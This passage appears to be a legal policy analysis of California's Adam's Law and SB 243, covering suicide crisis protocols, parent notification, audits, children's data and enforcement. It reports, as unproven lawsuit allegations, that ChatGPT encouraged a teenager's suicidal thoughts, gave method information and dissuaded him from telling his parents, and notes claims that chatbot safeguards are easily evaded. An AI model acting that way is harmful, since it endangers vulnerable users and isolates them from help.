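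The decision gives California limited help. It came early in a lawsuit over one death, while Adam's Law lists in advance the kinds of statements that operators must try to prevent. A company challenging the law could argue that such a list regulates speech more directly than a claim about a defective product does. If a court struck down the rule on flattery, for example, the other thirteen could remain in force because the law is severable.

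## Suicide and self-harm protocols

Adam's Law replaces SB 243's three duties toward minors but leaves its rule on suicide and self-harm unchanged. That rule, Section 22602(b), has covered users of every age since 1 January 2026. Starting on 1 July 2027, Adam's Law adds a second crisis protocol for children and, in Section 21812.5, duties that begin once an operator has warned a parent or learned of a child's death or serious self-harm.

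### The protocol for users of every age

As signed, SB 243 requires a published protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer any user who expresses such thoughts to a crisis service.

The threshold for a referral is low because nobody has to judge how serious the user is. A student who types "this exam makes me want to die" may get a hotline number. An unneeded referral does little harm, though a user who sees the number every week may stop reading it.

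The rule on content is harder to apply. The law requires only a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and leaves the design to the operator, so a sensible protocol can treat a book report differently from a plea for help. This flexibility matters because the rule, taken literally, could stop a chatbot from discussing a novel in which a character dies by suicide, or from talking with someone whose brother did.

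### The annual reports

Operators must still report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department, beginning on 1 July 2027. Each report must give the operator's number of crisis referrals for the preceding calendar year and describe its protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The first reports should cover 2026, SB 243's first year in force. Operators that bar children must also file, as must colleges whose chatbots meet SB 243's definition, even though Adam's Law excludes them.

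The referral count will be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the operator's filter reacts to every mention of death, while the count could be low because the chatbot missed most of the people who needed help. The law limits reports to these items, which don't include a breakdown by age, so the public probably won't learn how many referrals went to children.

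SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although the only number they must report is a count of referrals. An operator could describe its methods in its protocols but doesn't have to publish what it measured.

### The added steps for children

An operator that admits children will need a documented protocol to mitigate "any material risk" that its chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicide or self-harm to a child. The signed text on GovBuddy requires these steps:

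1. If a child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator tells the child in clear, age-appropriate language that the parent may receive a notice if the chatbot detects signs of risk to the child's safety or well-being.
2. The operator provides timely support within the service, including a clear referral to a crisis service.
3. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent as soon as practicable, or give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 (the national crisis line) or an equivalent helpline. It may do both.
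4. If it notifies the parent, it also tells the child that it is doing so.

In the June draft, the second step required an operator to refer a child once it determined that the child had expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm. The signed version omits that condition. Section 22602(b) still has a trigger for referral, so an operator that refers every child who expresses such thoughts should satisfy both laws.

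The older protocol also still matters for children because it covers more content. Adam's Law targets statements that *promote* suicide or self-harm. If a 14-year-old asked about a dangerous method and the chatbot gave a neutral, factual answer, the operator could argue that the answer didn't promote anything. It would have much more trouble arguing that the answer wasn't "self-harm content" under SB 243.

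In April, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill's crisis response duties lacked clear standards and would be hard to apply in live conversations. The final wording doesn't fully resolve that complaint because it doesn't define "credible" or "imminent". If a 15-year-old writes "I don't want to be here anymore" and then asks for help with chemistry, she should get a referral. But even a clinician who knows her would find it hard to judge whether she is in imminent danger, and the law doesn't specify whether software can make that judgment or a person must review the conversation.

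The emergency step also depends on what the operator "determines". This gives some advantage to an operator that makes little effort to assess threats, since it would seldom determine that one was imminent. Relying on this would be a mistake, however, because a protocol with no real way of recognizing an emergency would hardly mitigate a material risk.

### Parent or helpline

The operator makes the choice in the third step, not the child or the parent. An operator could choose the helpline option for every child and never notify a parent of an imminent threat, even when the accounts are linked. Senator Steve Padilla's office overstated the bill's effect when it described the bill as "requiring notice to a parent" if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

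The two options also differ in that a parent can go into the child's room, whereas a helpline button does nothing unless the child presses it. If a teenager ignores the button, the operator has still taken one of the two required actions. For most children with a linked parent, the safest course would be to offer the helpline immediately and also notify the parent.

Many children will have no linked parent, so the operator can only use the helpline option. If a child does have one, the operator can notify the parent only if the notice "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". For example, if a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to die because her father beats her, a message to him could put her in more danger, so the operator has to give her direct access to a helpline instead.

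This exception is necessary but will be hard to use well. An operator knows about the father only if the girl has mentioned him, and a child who is frightened of a parent may not explain why. The law also doesn't specify what a notice should contain, so an operator can reduce the danger considerably by keeping it short. "Please check on your daughter now" reveals much less than a transcript, which could expose a teenager's sexuality or a complaint about the parent who receives it.

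### Earlier deadlines

The deadline for notifying a parent changed at least twice, and so did the event that triggered it.

| Version of SB 1119 | When the operator had to notify a linked parent | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Version that TechNet described | On detecting a "substantial risk" | 24 hours |
| April and June drafts | When the child's account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm | 12 hours |
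| Signed law | On a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the operator gives direct helpline access instead | As soon as practicable |

The 24-hour deadline in TechNet's letter probably comes from the March draft. The letter appears in the California Legislature's July analysis, but the bill then before the committee had a 12-hour deadline. The April and June analyses also give 12 hours, and the version analyzed in April already included changes requested by another Senate committee.

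"As soon as practicable" could be stricter than either number. Twelve hours is a long time when a child is in immediate danger, and software that has detected the danger can send a message within seconds. But the phrase also lets a slow operator argue that it needed time to review the conversation.

The signed law limits crisis notices to suicide and self-harm. The drafts tied them to "covered harm", which includes financial harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, as well as physical and severe psychological harm. A parent might therefore have received an alert because a child seemed likely to lose money. The narrower trigger matters more than the deadline because it makes the notices rarer and easier to take seriously.

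The advance warning still fits the old trigger for notifying parents better than the new, narrower one. Operators must tell a linked child that a parent may receive a notice about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being". A 16-year-old could reasonably take this to mean that the chatbot will report her for feeling sad, which the law doesn't require.

### After a warning, a serious injury or a death

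SB 243 has nothing like Section 21812.5. Its duties begin when an operator has given a crisis notice under the child protocol, or when it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. The operator must then, as soon as practicable:

- notify a parent, if it hasn't already done so and if notice is practicable;
- preserve, for at least three years and in a form that people can use and export, any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it.

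The operator also can't delete the child's account while it is linked to a preserved record or to one the operator must keep under the rules for lawsuits. Parents keep whatever right they have under California's privacy law to request their child's personal information, though federal law may limit that right.

The signed law adds a duty to preserve conversations about suicide, which could determine whether a family ever learns what happened to their child. The July analysis doesn't mention this duty. The signed law also drops the June draft's default of deleting conversations within 48 hours, which would have made it much harder for families to find out.

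That protection has a drawback for a child who survives. A 14-year-old who recovers and wants to erase her conversations about self-harm can't have the account deleted for at least three years. The law only requires the operator to keep records that indicate self-harm, so the operator could presumably delete her other chats if she asked.

Three parts of the section look like drafting problems:

- The phrase "based on the child user's conversations" could describe how the operator *knows* about the harm or what *caused* it. Under the first reading, an operator that learned of a death only from a news report might owe nothing. Under the second, the operator would have to accept that its chatbot played a part before the duty applied, which few companies would do voluntarily. The first reading makes more sense, but it leaves out deaths that the chat itself doesn't reveal.
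- The exception for dangerous parents is missing here. If an operator withholds a notice because of an abusive father and the girl then seriously harms herself, Section 21812.5 directs it to notify "a parent, if practicable". It could contact her mother instead, if it has her details. Otherwise it would have to argue that a dangerous notice isn't a practicable one.
- An operator that chooses the helpline option has probably not given "notice", so the threat alone doesn't require it to preserve anything. A company could therefore avoid both telling the parent and saving the conversation, provided it didn't later learn of serious self-harm or a death.

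The last problem is the most serious because it gives operators an incentive to choose the option that involves parents least. Requiring them to preserve records after *any* imminent threat would have removed that incentive.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, who died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman over his death in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which no jury has decided. They filed the case in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, with claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

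The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government reports a claim that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for self-harm.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The company wrote that its priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse". The post doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

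Supporters of the bill sometimes presented the family's allegations as fact. Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote that Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", and the April analysis for the Senate states without qualification that the chatbot convinced him to hide signs from his parents. Lawmakers acted before a court had found these claims true, though one may eventually do so.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the Raines' case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a judge took charge of the group. OpenAI supported the coordination, but Matthew Raine opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project, which helps represent the Raines, describes the lawsuits in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

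By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the group of cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases, including one filed by Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias had used ChatGPT before he died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* says the families don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

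### Which duties would have applied?

Neither law was in force when Adam died, so neither gives the Raines a claim over the events before his death. For comparison, the table assumes that both laws applied in full, the allegations are true, and OpenAI had determined his age.

| What the Raines allege | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts | Refer him to a crisis service | Refer him, and take an emergency step if OpenAI determined that the threat was credible and imminent |
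| ChatGPT validated those thoughts and gave information about methods | Maintain a protocol for preventing self-harm content | Mitigate the risk of statements promoting suicide, and try to prevent encouragement of self-harm |
| ChatGPT dissuaded him from telling his parents | No specific duty | Try to stop the chatbot from discouraging him |
| Adam died | No specific duty | If OpenAI knew, notify a parent if practicable and preserve the relevant records |

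SB 243 would have required a referral whenever Adam expressed suicidal thoughts, but that wouldn't have been enough to help him, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and undermine that referral in the next. The new law's rules on chatbot conduct address that problem more directly than another referral would.

It is less clear that the emergency step would have applied in time. According to the complaint, as quoted in the July analysis, ChatGPT referred to a date Adam had given for his suicide that was months later than his actual death. An operator that relied on that date could have judged the threat credible but not imminent. The rest of the alleged conversation pointed to a much more immediate danger, so a good protocol would have to weigh everything a child writes, not just a stated plan.

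Even if OpenAI had recognized the emergency, Adam's Law might not have required it to tell Adam's parents. According to the July analysis, OpenAI announced linked parent accounts, with alerts when a teenager is in acute distress, only after the family sued. Without a linked account, OpenAI would have had to give Adam direct access to a helpline, and it could have chosen to do only that even if his account had been linked.

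### Evidence on how chatbots respond

The July analysis cites a February 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general that reviewed others' findings on chatbots. Some studies showed possible benefits overall, but investigations by journalists and clinicians suggested that the products were "not robust in terms of the quality and safety of their responses". This warning is about chatbots in general and includes no rate at which they miss suicidal statements and no separate testing of teenagers.

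The June analysis goes further, stating that many companion chatbots have no protocol for detecting or responding to suicidal ideation, and that users can easily get around the safeguards of those whose operators claim to have one. It supports this mainly with news reports of individual tragedies.

Lawyers for other plaintiffs made a similar argument in the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's order. They contended that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress or respond to it properly, and that it misses chances to help when a user shows doubt about a dangerous belief or plan. The second point matters because a chatbot can avoid all forbidden content and still miss the moment when a child is most willing to accept help. These are arguments from one side of a lawsuit.

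The July analysis also lists deaths that families have linked to chatbots. Besides Adam's, these include the deaths of a 13-year-old in Colorado who had used Character.AI and a 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT. If the allegations are accurate, chatbots can respond disastrously, but the lawsuits can't show how often this happens, because families don't sue when a chatbot suggests a hotline and the child calls it. The ChatGPT cases concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable ones, which may respond better or worse.

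A company that detects a threat may still not respond adequately. In a case from Canada, OpenAI's systems flagged an 18-year-old's posts about gun violence, and the company banned her account but didn't alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI then discovered that she had opened another account. The posts concerned violence against others, but the case supports California's decision to regulate what companies do after detection, because a ban can leave the danger unchanged.

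False alarms are also a problem, especially when real emergencies are rare. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 50 of them are in imminent danger. A detector that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 45 teenagers who are in danger and about 1,000 who are not, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. An operator could reduce the errors by having trained people review flagged conversations before anyone contacts a parent, but that would take time and expose a child's private messages to strangers. The operator could also offer the helpline to everyone the software flags and notify parents only in the clearest cases, which the law's two options allow.

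### Whether to tell parents

The argument for telling parents is strong when a child may die that day, because a parent can stay with the child, call a doctor or drive to a hospital, and a chatbot cannot. The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT steered Adam away from his family strengthens the argument, since a child may not ask for help if his main confidant discourages it.

Forty-two state attorneys general took a more cautious approach when they wrote to AI companies in December 2025. They asked each company to publish a protocol defining "whether and when" it would report conversations about self-harm to parents, mental health professionals or the police. Publishing these protocols would let families know each company's policy in advance without requiring every company to adopt the same one.

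The main concern about notifying parents is that it could stop children from talking about suicidal thoughts. Research quoted in the July analysis found that many users value companion chatbots because they feel free from judgment and social pressure. A teenager who learns that her mother may get an alert could hide her suicidal thoughts, use an app with no linked account or claim to be joking. The analysis cites no data on how many teenagers would do this, but the risk is plausible and would fall on the children who most need the protocol.

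Notifying parents secretly would probably do more damage than telling the child. A child who discovered that a chatbot had reported her without telling her might never confide in one again, or in the parent who received the message. Adam's Law avoids this by requiring that the child be warned in advance and told when the notice is sent. In April, Senate committee staff called the earlier, broader version of these notices a minimal imposition that served the state's compelling interest in protecting children.

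The wording of the advance warning remains a problem, but operators can partly fix it themselves. The law requires them to mention potential risks to a child's safety or well-being, but it doesn't stop them from explaining what they will actually report. A company could tell a 15-year-old that she can talk about feeling sad, angry or hopeless without her parents hearing about it, and that it will contact them only if it believes her life is in immediate danger. It would then have to keep that promise even when a detector flags something less serious.

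## Risk assessments, audits and children's data

As enacted, SB 243 did not require operators to test whether their chatbots were safe for children, or to let an outsider check their compliance with the law. As of July 2025, according to the California Legislature, the bill required regular third-party audits and a summary of the findings on the operator's website. Lawmakers removed the audits on 4 September, six days before the Assembly passed the bill, and relied on companies' own reports instead. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) includes a letter from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that withdrew its support over this and three other changes. TechNet later wrote that lawmakers removed the audits after companies had shown how burdensome they would be and how much confidential information they could expose.

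Adam's Law brings back the audits and adds risk assessments, published safety policies, incident reporting, and limits on advertising and the use of children's data.

### The risk assessment

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new companion chatbot or a substantially modified one. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. The signed text on GovBuddy lists four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

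- physical or financial harm that is reasonably foreseeable, such as an injury from a dare or a large bill for virtual gifts;
- severe psychological or emotional harm that is reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects;
- discrimination that violates state or federal law.

Psychological harm is the hardest to assess. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that children's resilience varies too much for anyone to know how a hypothetical reasonable child would react. The objection is fair, but the reasonable-child standard may be worse for children than for companies. A typical 13-year-old might shrug off a remark that would devastate a depressed one, so an operator that tests only for typical reactions could miss the children most at risk. The June draft addressed this by requiring operators to assess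 children's known vulnerabilities and how risks differ between age groups, but the signed law has neither requirement. Operators still have to consider whether a depressed teenager might hurt herself, because the law's category of physical harm doesn't depend on how a reasonable child would react.

The operator must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each covered harm and describe its methods in general terms. It must cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) it consulted, and describe any other tests it ran and any child safety experts who helped design them. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This rule is sensible because a model can do well on a familiar test and still respond badly in a long conversation with a lonely 12-year-old.

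On a literal reading of "any", an operator that evaluated nothing would have nothing to summarize. A court would probably expect more from an assessment that the law calls "comprehensive", but the law sets no minimum number or quality of tests.

After the assessment, the operator must take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk to children that it identified. The Chamber overstated this duty when it complained that operators would have to foresee and prevent every future harm, since the law requires only reasonable measures against risks the operator has found. The duty seems more likely to require too little, because a company that looks less carefully will find fewer risks that it has to mitigate.

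The June draft required an assessment every year. Under the signed law, a company that substantially updates its chatbot four times a year may need four assessments, although one assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots. The Chamber had asked for more time for existing chatbots, and under the final wording, a chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 doesn't need an assessment until its operator substantially changes it.

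For 11 days in August, the bill included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor. Drafts posted by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organization, show that the first of the two August amendments added this duty and deleted SB 243's three duties. The second amendment removed the general duty but did not restore the other three. The law therefore does not directly forbid an operator from releasing a chatbot that is still quite dangerous after reasonable mitigation.

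### Safety policies, interface tests and incident reports

Operators must publish a child safety policy and keep it accurate, but they don't have to publish their risk assessments. The policy must describe in general terms how they designed the chatbot to prevent covered harms and how the chatbot responds when it detects one. It must also explain how the operator identifies children and follows the rules on advertising, data, default settings, crises and chatbot conduct. SB 243 requires operators to publish their crisis protocols, but not to explain how they handle other risks to children.

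A parent could use these policies to compare two companies' promises, but not their chatbots' test results. Publishing safety test results would have been more useful, and the 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies in their December 2025 letter to commit to doing so before each launch.

When operators test whether people can find and use the safety features, they must use representative samples of children and parents. They must also document their design decisions, but the law sets no passing score for these tests and doesn't require operators to publish the results. If half the parents in a test couldn't find the time limits, the operator would have trouble arguing that its controls were clear.

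Operators must also give third parties a way to report incidents that involve a risk to children. For example, a teacher could report a disturbing chat seen on a student's phone. The Attorney General must open a separate channel for consumer complaints by 1 January 2028. Senator Steve Padilla's office described a single reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", but operators don't have to send the state the reports they receive.

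The law doesn't require anyone to answer these reports or publish how many arrive. Lawmakers dropped a feature of the June draft that would have let people read other reports made through an operator's channel. A parent could have used it to find out whether other families had the same problem.

### Which operators need an audit

In a child safety audit, an independent auditor examines the internal controls and systems that an operator uses to comply with the new chapter. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later. A chatbot that launches in March 2028 can therefore run for about nine months without an audit. The operator must then arrange an audit every two years. It also needs one before it releases a substantial modification that, according to its own risk assessment, increases the risk to children.

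The last requirement may be easy to avoid. In 2030, for example, a large company might add a voice feature and find in tests that 14-year-olds are more likely to follow harmful advice when they hear it spoken. It might then restrict the feature, test it again and find no increase in risk. The law doesn't specify whether to compare the risks before or after mitigation. An audit could delay the launch, so the company would have a good reason to use the second result.

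Operators with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits until 2032. A May 2026 analysis for the Senate Appropriations Committee cites an estimate that people around the world use more than 100 companion chatbot apps. Few of the companies behind them are likely to earn $500 million a year. The first audits will therefore mostly cover large companies with general-purpose assistants, while many businesses that specialize in companion chatbots will be exempt. The exemption is much easier to justify by the cost of audits than by the risk of the products.

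The exemption has two other weaknesses:

- It depends on the revenue of "an operator" and doesn't mention parent companies or affiliates. A large company might try to qualify by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.
- It ends without a new deadline. If a small company released its chatbot in 2028, the 2029 deadline for a first audit will be long past when the duty starts to apply to it in 2032. To be safe, the company would need to finish an audit during 2031.

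### AB 1405 and the two versions of Section 21814

The audit section has two versions because lawmakers didn't yet know whether AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to regulate AI auditors, would take effect by 1 January 2027.

AB 1405 became law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Secretary of State filed it as Chapter 178 on 9 September, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. The bill has no urgency clause and sets no later effective date, so under California's ordinary rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the last day that satisfies the condition.

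Both versions have the same schedule and revenue exemption. The version that will not apply bars financial ties between auditor and operator, forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The version that will apply omits these rules and relies on AB 1405 instead. The official summary at the head of Adam's Law still mentions the certification under penalty of perjury, so articles based on it may describe a requirement that will never take effect.

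From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from conducting an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without first registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered auditor must:

- follow widely recognized industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available";
- turn down audits where its ties to the company would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, or where it would be checking its own work;
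- exclude staff who worked for the company in the past 12 months on the matters under audit;
- give the company a signed report that covers the results, any suitable fixes and the limits of the audit;
- keep its reports and supporting evidence for at least 10 years.

Licensed accountants must also register, but they can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that accountants' scope of practice already covered such work.

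An earlier draft of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hoped to join the company a month later might hesitate to criticize it.

The timing is a bigger problem, because AB 1405's registration requirement begins on the same day that the first audits of existing chatbots are due. Operators will have to complete nearly all of those audits before auditors need to register or follow the rules for registered auditors. The version of Section 21814 with its own independence rules won't apply either. For this first round, the main safeguard is Adam's Law's definition of an audit, which requires "an independent third-party auditor" but doesn't specify what makes one independent.

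Under another clause of AB 1405, the new rules don't "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits under any statute that becomes operative before the bill's "effective dates". The audit section of Adam's Law becomes operative in 2027, so if those dates include the start of registration in 2029, an operator could argue that AB 1405 never applies to child safety audits. A court would probably reject that argument, since lawmakers removed the independence rules from Adam's Law on the assumption that AB 1405 would supply them.

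### Who sees the results

| Document | Who can see it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the findings | Attorney General | 30 business days after the operator receives the audit |
| High-level summary | The public, on the operator's website | 90 days after the operator receives the audit |
| Full report | The operator, and the Attorney General if they request it "for cause" | 30 business days after the request |

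The operator, not the auditor, writes both summaries. A company officer must attest that the Attorney General's version is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General could request the full report "for cause" to check a suspicious summary, but the law doesn't define that term, and a misleading summary might not raise suspicion.

When the operator hands over a full report, it can redact trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it for enforcement. This confidentiality rule doesn't mention the operator's own copy, which a family suing the company might try to obtain. It also doesn't clearly cover the summary sent to the Attorney General, so a journalist could argue that the summary is a public record.

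### Cost, secrecy and the weaker final rules

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described much stricter rules in its July analysis of the June draft:

| Feature | June draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year, starting 180 days after the Attorney General adopts regulations | Every two years, with an extra audit before some riskier changes |
| Standards for auditors | Set by the Attorney General | Mostly left to AB 1405 |
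| Full reports | Sent to the Attorney General | Available to the Attorney General for cause |
| Outside researchers | Could apply for anonymized, combined audit data | No access |
| State's annual public report on audits | Required from 2028 | Dropped |

Companies had objected strongly to the cost. The Chamber wrote that businesses subject to European audit rules had spent millions of dollars on outside fees, had few qualified auditors to choose from, and had to start a new audit as soon as one ended. It did not break down these costs.

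The signed law largely answers these objections. Even a $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that needs one before 2032 1% of a year's revenue, usually every other year. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and operators can reuse an audit prepared for another law if its scope is similar enough. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill overall, had also recommended the two-year cycle, so it wasn't only a concession to industry.

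Illinois has a heavier schedule for a different kind of audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a 2026 law that requires annual audits, starting in 2028, of companies that develop the most advanced models and earn more than $500 million a year. Those audits check compliance with the state's rules for advanced AI, not protections for children, so California probably couldn't accept them as a substitute.

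TechNet warned that audits would force companies to show sensitive technical information to outsiders. The final law lets operators require auditors to review material on company premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. These restrictions protect trade secrets but could make audits worse. They may also conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep evidence for 10 years, because auditors can't easily do that if the company won't let them take any of it away.

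The Chamber argued more convincingly that an audit needs clear criteria, and that even researchers who specialize in technology's effects on children haven't reached firm conclusions. The Attorney General's regulations would at least have set procedures for checking compliance, but the Chamber opposed letting the Attorney General write the rules, and lawmakers dropped them. AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt regulations but doesn't require it to write child safety standards. A related bill, SB 813, would have created a state commission to publish criteria for AI audits, at least in the July version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed.

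Without such standards, an audit may mainly show whether a company followed its own procedures. The auditor has to describe the tests the company ran on its safety measures, but doesn't have to run new ones. An auditor could confirm that a company has a policy against flattery and trains its staff on it without posing as a 13-year-old to see what the chatbot says.

Supporters still have a good case for requiring audits. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that outside checks would make companies accountable, and the 42 attorneys general had recommended independent audits that regulators could review. A company decides for itself how hard to look for risks and whether a change makes its chatbot more dangerous. Even a limited audit lets an outsider question those decisions, and the company must keep the full report while it offers the chatbot and for five years afterward.

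### Advertising and personal data

Section 21813 also takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bans showing children cross-context behavioral advertising, or ads based on what someone does across different companies' websites and apps. Operators also can't use personal information about a child to target ads in a chat, except for limited contextual advertising.

Under that exception, an operator can choose an ad using the child's age, approximate location, device, and any interest in goods or services the child expresses during the session. The ad must be age-appropriate and clearly labeled, and the operator can't use this information to build a profile.

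For example, a 15-year-old asks which running shoes are best for beginners and then mentions that she hates her body. The operator can show her an ad for running shoes during that session. It can't use her remark about her body to pick an ad for a diet plan, or add her interest in shoes to a profile for later. But if she asks where to buy diet pills, she has expressed an interest in a product. The operator could then show her an ad for them only if the ad counted as "age-appropriate", a term the law doesn't define.

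Supporters worried about this kind of disclosure. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy wrote that many developers had announced plans to use chat data for advertising, which it called "the ultimate commodification of intimacy". The final rules prevent most such use, though the June draft would have banned all product ads in children's chats.

Operators can't sell personal information they gather from a child through the chatbot, even if a parent agrees. They can use or share it only as needed to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety and security, to comply with the law or defend legal claims, or as the chapter otherwise allows. An earlier draft covered all of a child's personal information, wherever the company got it, and allowed only uses that the bill expressly authorized, but it authorized none. The Chamber pointed out both problems, and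 the signed text fixes them.

The ban on dark patterns would prevent an operator from, for example, putting a large button for raising the time limit next to a tiny gray link for keeping it.

These limits would make it expensive for a company that earns money from targeted ads to give every user the children's protections instead of determining users' ages.

The law doesn't mention using children's chats to train AI models. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked lawmakers to ban the practice. An operator could argue that it needs the chats to maintain its service, but a chatbot can answer a child's question without saving the conversation to train a later model. The operator would have a stronger argument under the exception for safety, which would probably let it use children's messages to train a system that detects suicidal thoughts, but it would struggle to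 justify using them to make its chatbot more engaging.

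## Who can enforce each law, and for how much

SB 243 created only one way to enforce its rules, a private lawsuit. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law has no civil penalties. Adam's Law also lets public prosecutors seek large penalties, even if no child was harmed, but families must meet stricter conditions before they can sue.

### SB 243's $1,000 per violation

Section 22605 of the signed text on LegiScan lets anyone with an "injury in fact", adult or child, sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 is statutory damages, which a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size.

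Under SB 243, a plaintiff needs a real injury, so a missed reminder isn't enough by itself. But the law doesn't require a financial loss or set a minimum level of distress, which makes it useful for harms that are hard to price. Few lawyers would take a case worth $200, but they might if the law guaranteed $1,000 for each of several violations and made the company pay their fees.

This remedy still applies to the duties that SB 243 keeps: the general AI notice, the crisis protocol, the suitability warning and the annual reports. Some of these are much easier to sue over than others. A mother could argue that she would have kept her 12-year-old off an app if it had displayed the warning, but it's hard to see how a late annual report would injure a user.

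Once the repeal takes effect, failing to send a three-hour reminder or guard against explicit images will no longer violate SB 243, so nobody will be able to claim $1,000 for a new failure. This doesn't settle whether the repeal also ends claims over earlier failures.

*California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, an early analysis by the corporate law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that damages "can be massive" and that consumers might bring class actions. One violation for each of 10,000 users would come to $10 million before fees. However, each of those users would need to have been injured, which makes a class action harder to win than that total suggests.

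Crowell & Moring also warned of actions by state attorneys general. SB 243 doesn't mention them, but California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets public prosecutors sue over business practices that violate other laws.

### What public prosecutors can seek

Section 21816 of Adam's Law lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county attorneys seek a penalty for each violation. A court calculates the penalty per affected child, up to $5,000 for each child if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. The signed text on GovBuddy doesn't list factors for judges to consider when setting a lower amount.

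Prosecutors can sue over any part of the new chapter without proving harm, but they need an "affected child" to calculate a penalty, and the law doesn't define that term. If an operator fails to send an AI notice, the affected child is clearly the one who should have received it. If an audit is six months late, a prosecutor could argue that the delay affected every child who used the chatbot during that time, while the operator could argue it affected nobody.

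The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked lawmakers to define "negligent" and "intentional". The Assembly Judiciary Committee replied in its June analysis that courts already use both terms widely in injury cases. An operator whose notices stop because of a careless software update has probably been negligent. If the operator learns of the fault and leaves it unfixed because children chat longer without notices, a prosecutor could fairly call the violation intentional.

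Under Section 21816, only the Attorney General can seek an injunction on the public's behalf, though an injured child can also seek one. District attorneys may be able to seek one under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) instead, because Adam's Law bars only private UCL claims.

The penalty goes to the office that brought the case or, if the Attorney General sued, to a state fund for law enforcement. This gives local prosecutors a financial reason to take these cases, but a child who needs money for therapy has to bring a separate claim.

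### What a family has to prove

Under Adam's Law, a child who suffers "actual harm", or a parent or guardian acting for the child, can seek actual damages, attorney's fees and an injunction. *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (Gonzalez, 2026) points out that a technical violation alone doesn't entitle anyone to damages, and the law has no statutory damages for families.

SB 243 sets $1,000 as the minimum award, while Adam's Law lets a family sue over a financial loss only if it is more than $1,000. If a chatbot persuades a 12-year-old to spend $900 on virtual gifts to save their friendship, her parents can't sue under Adam's Law to recover the money. If she spends $1,100, they can sue for the full amount. Ten families that lost $900 each can't combine their losses to reach the threshold, because it applies to each child separately.

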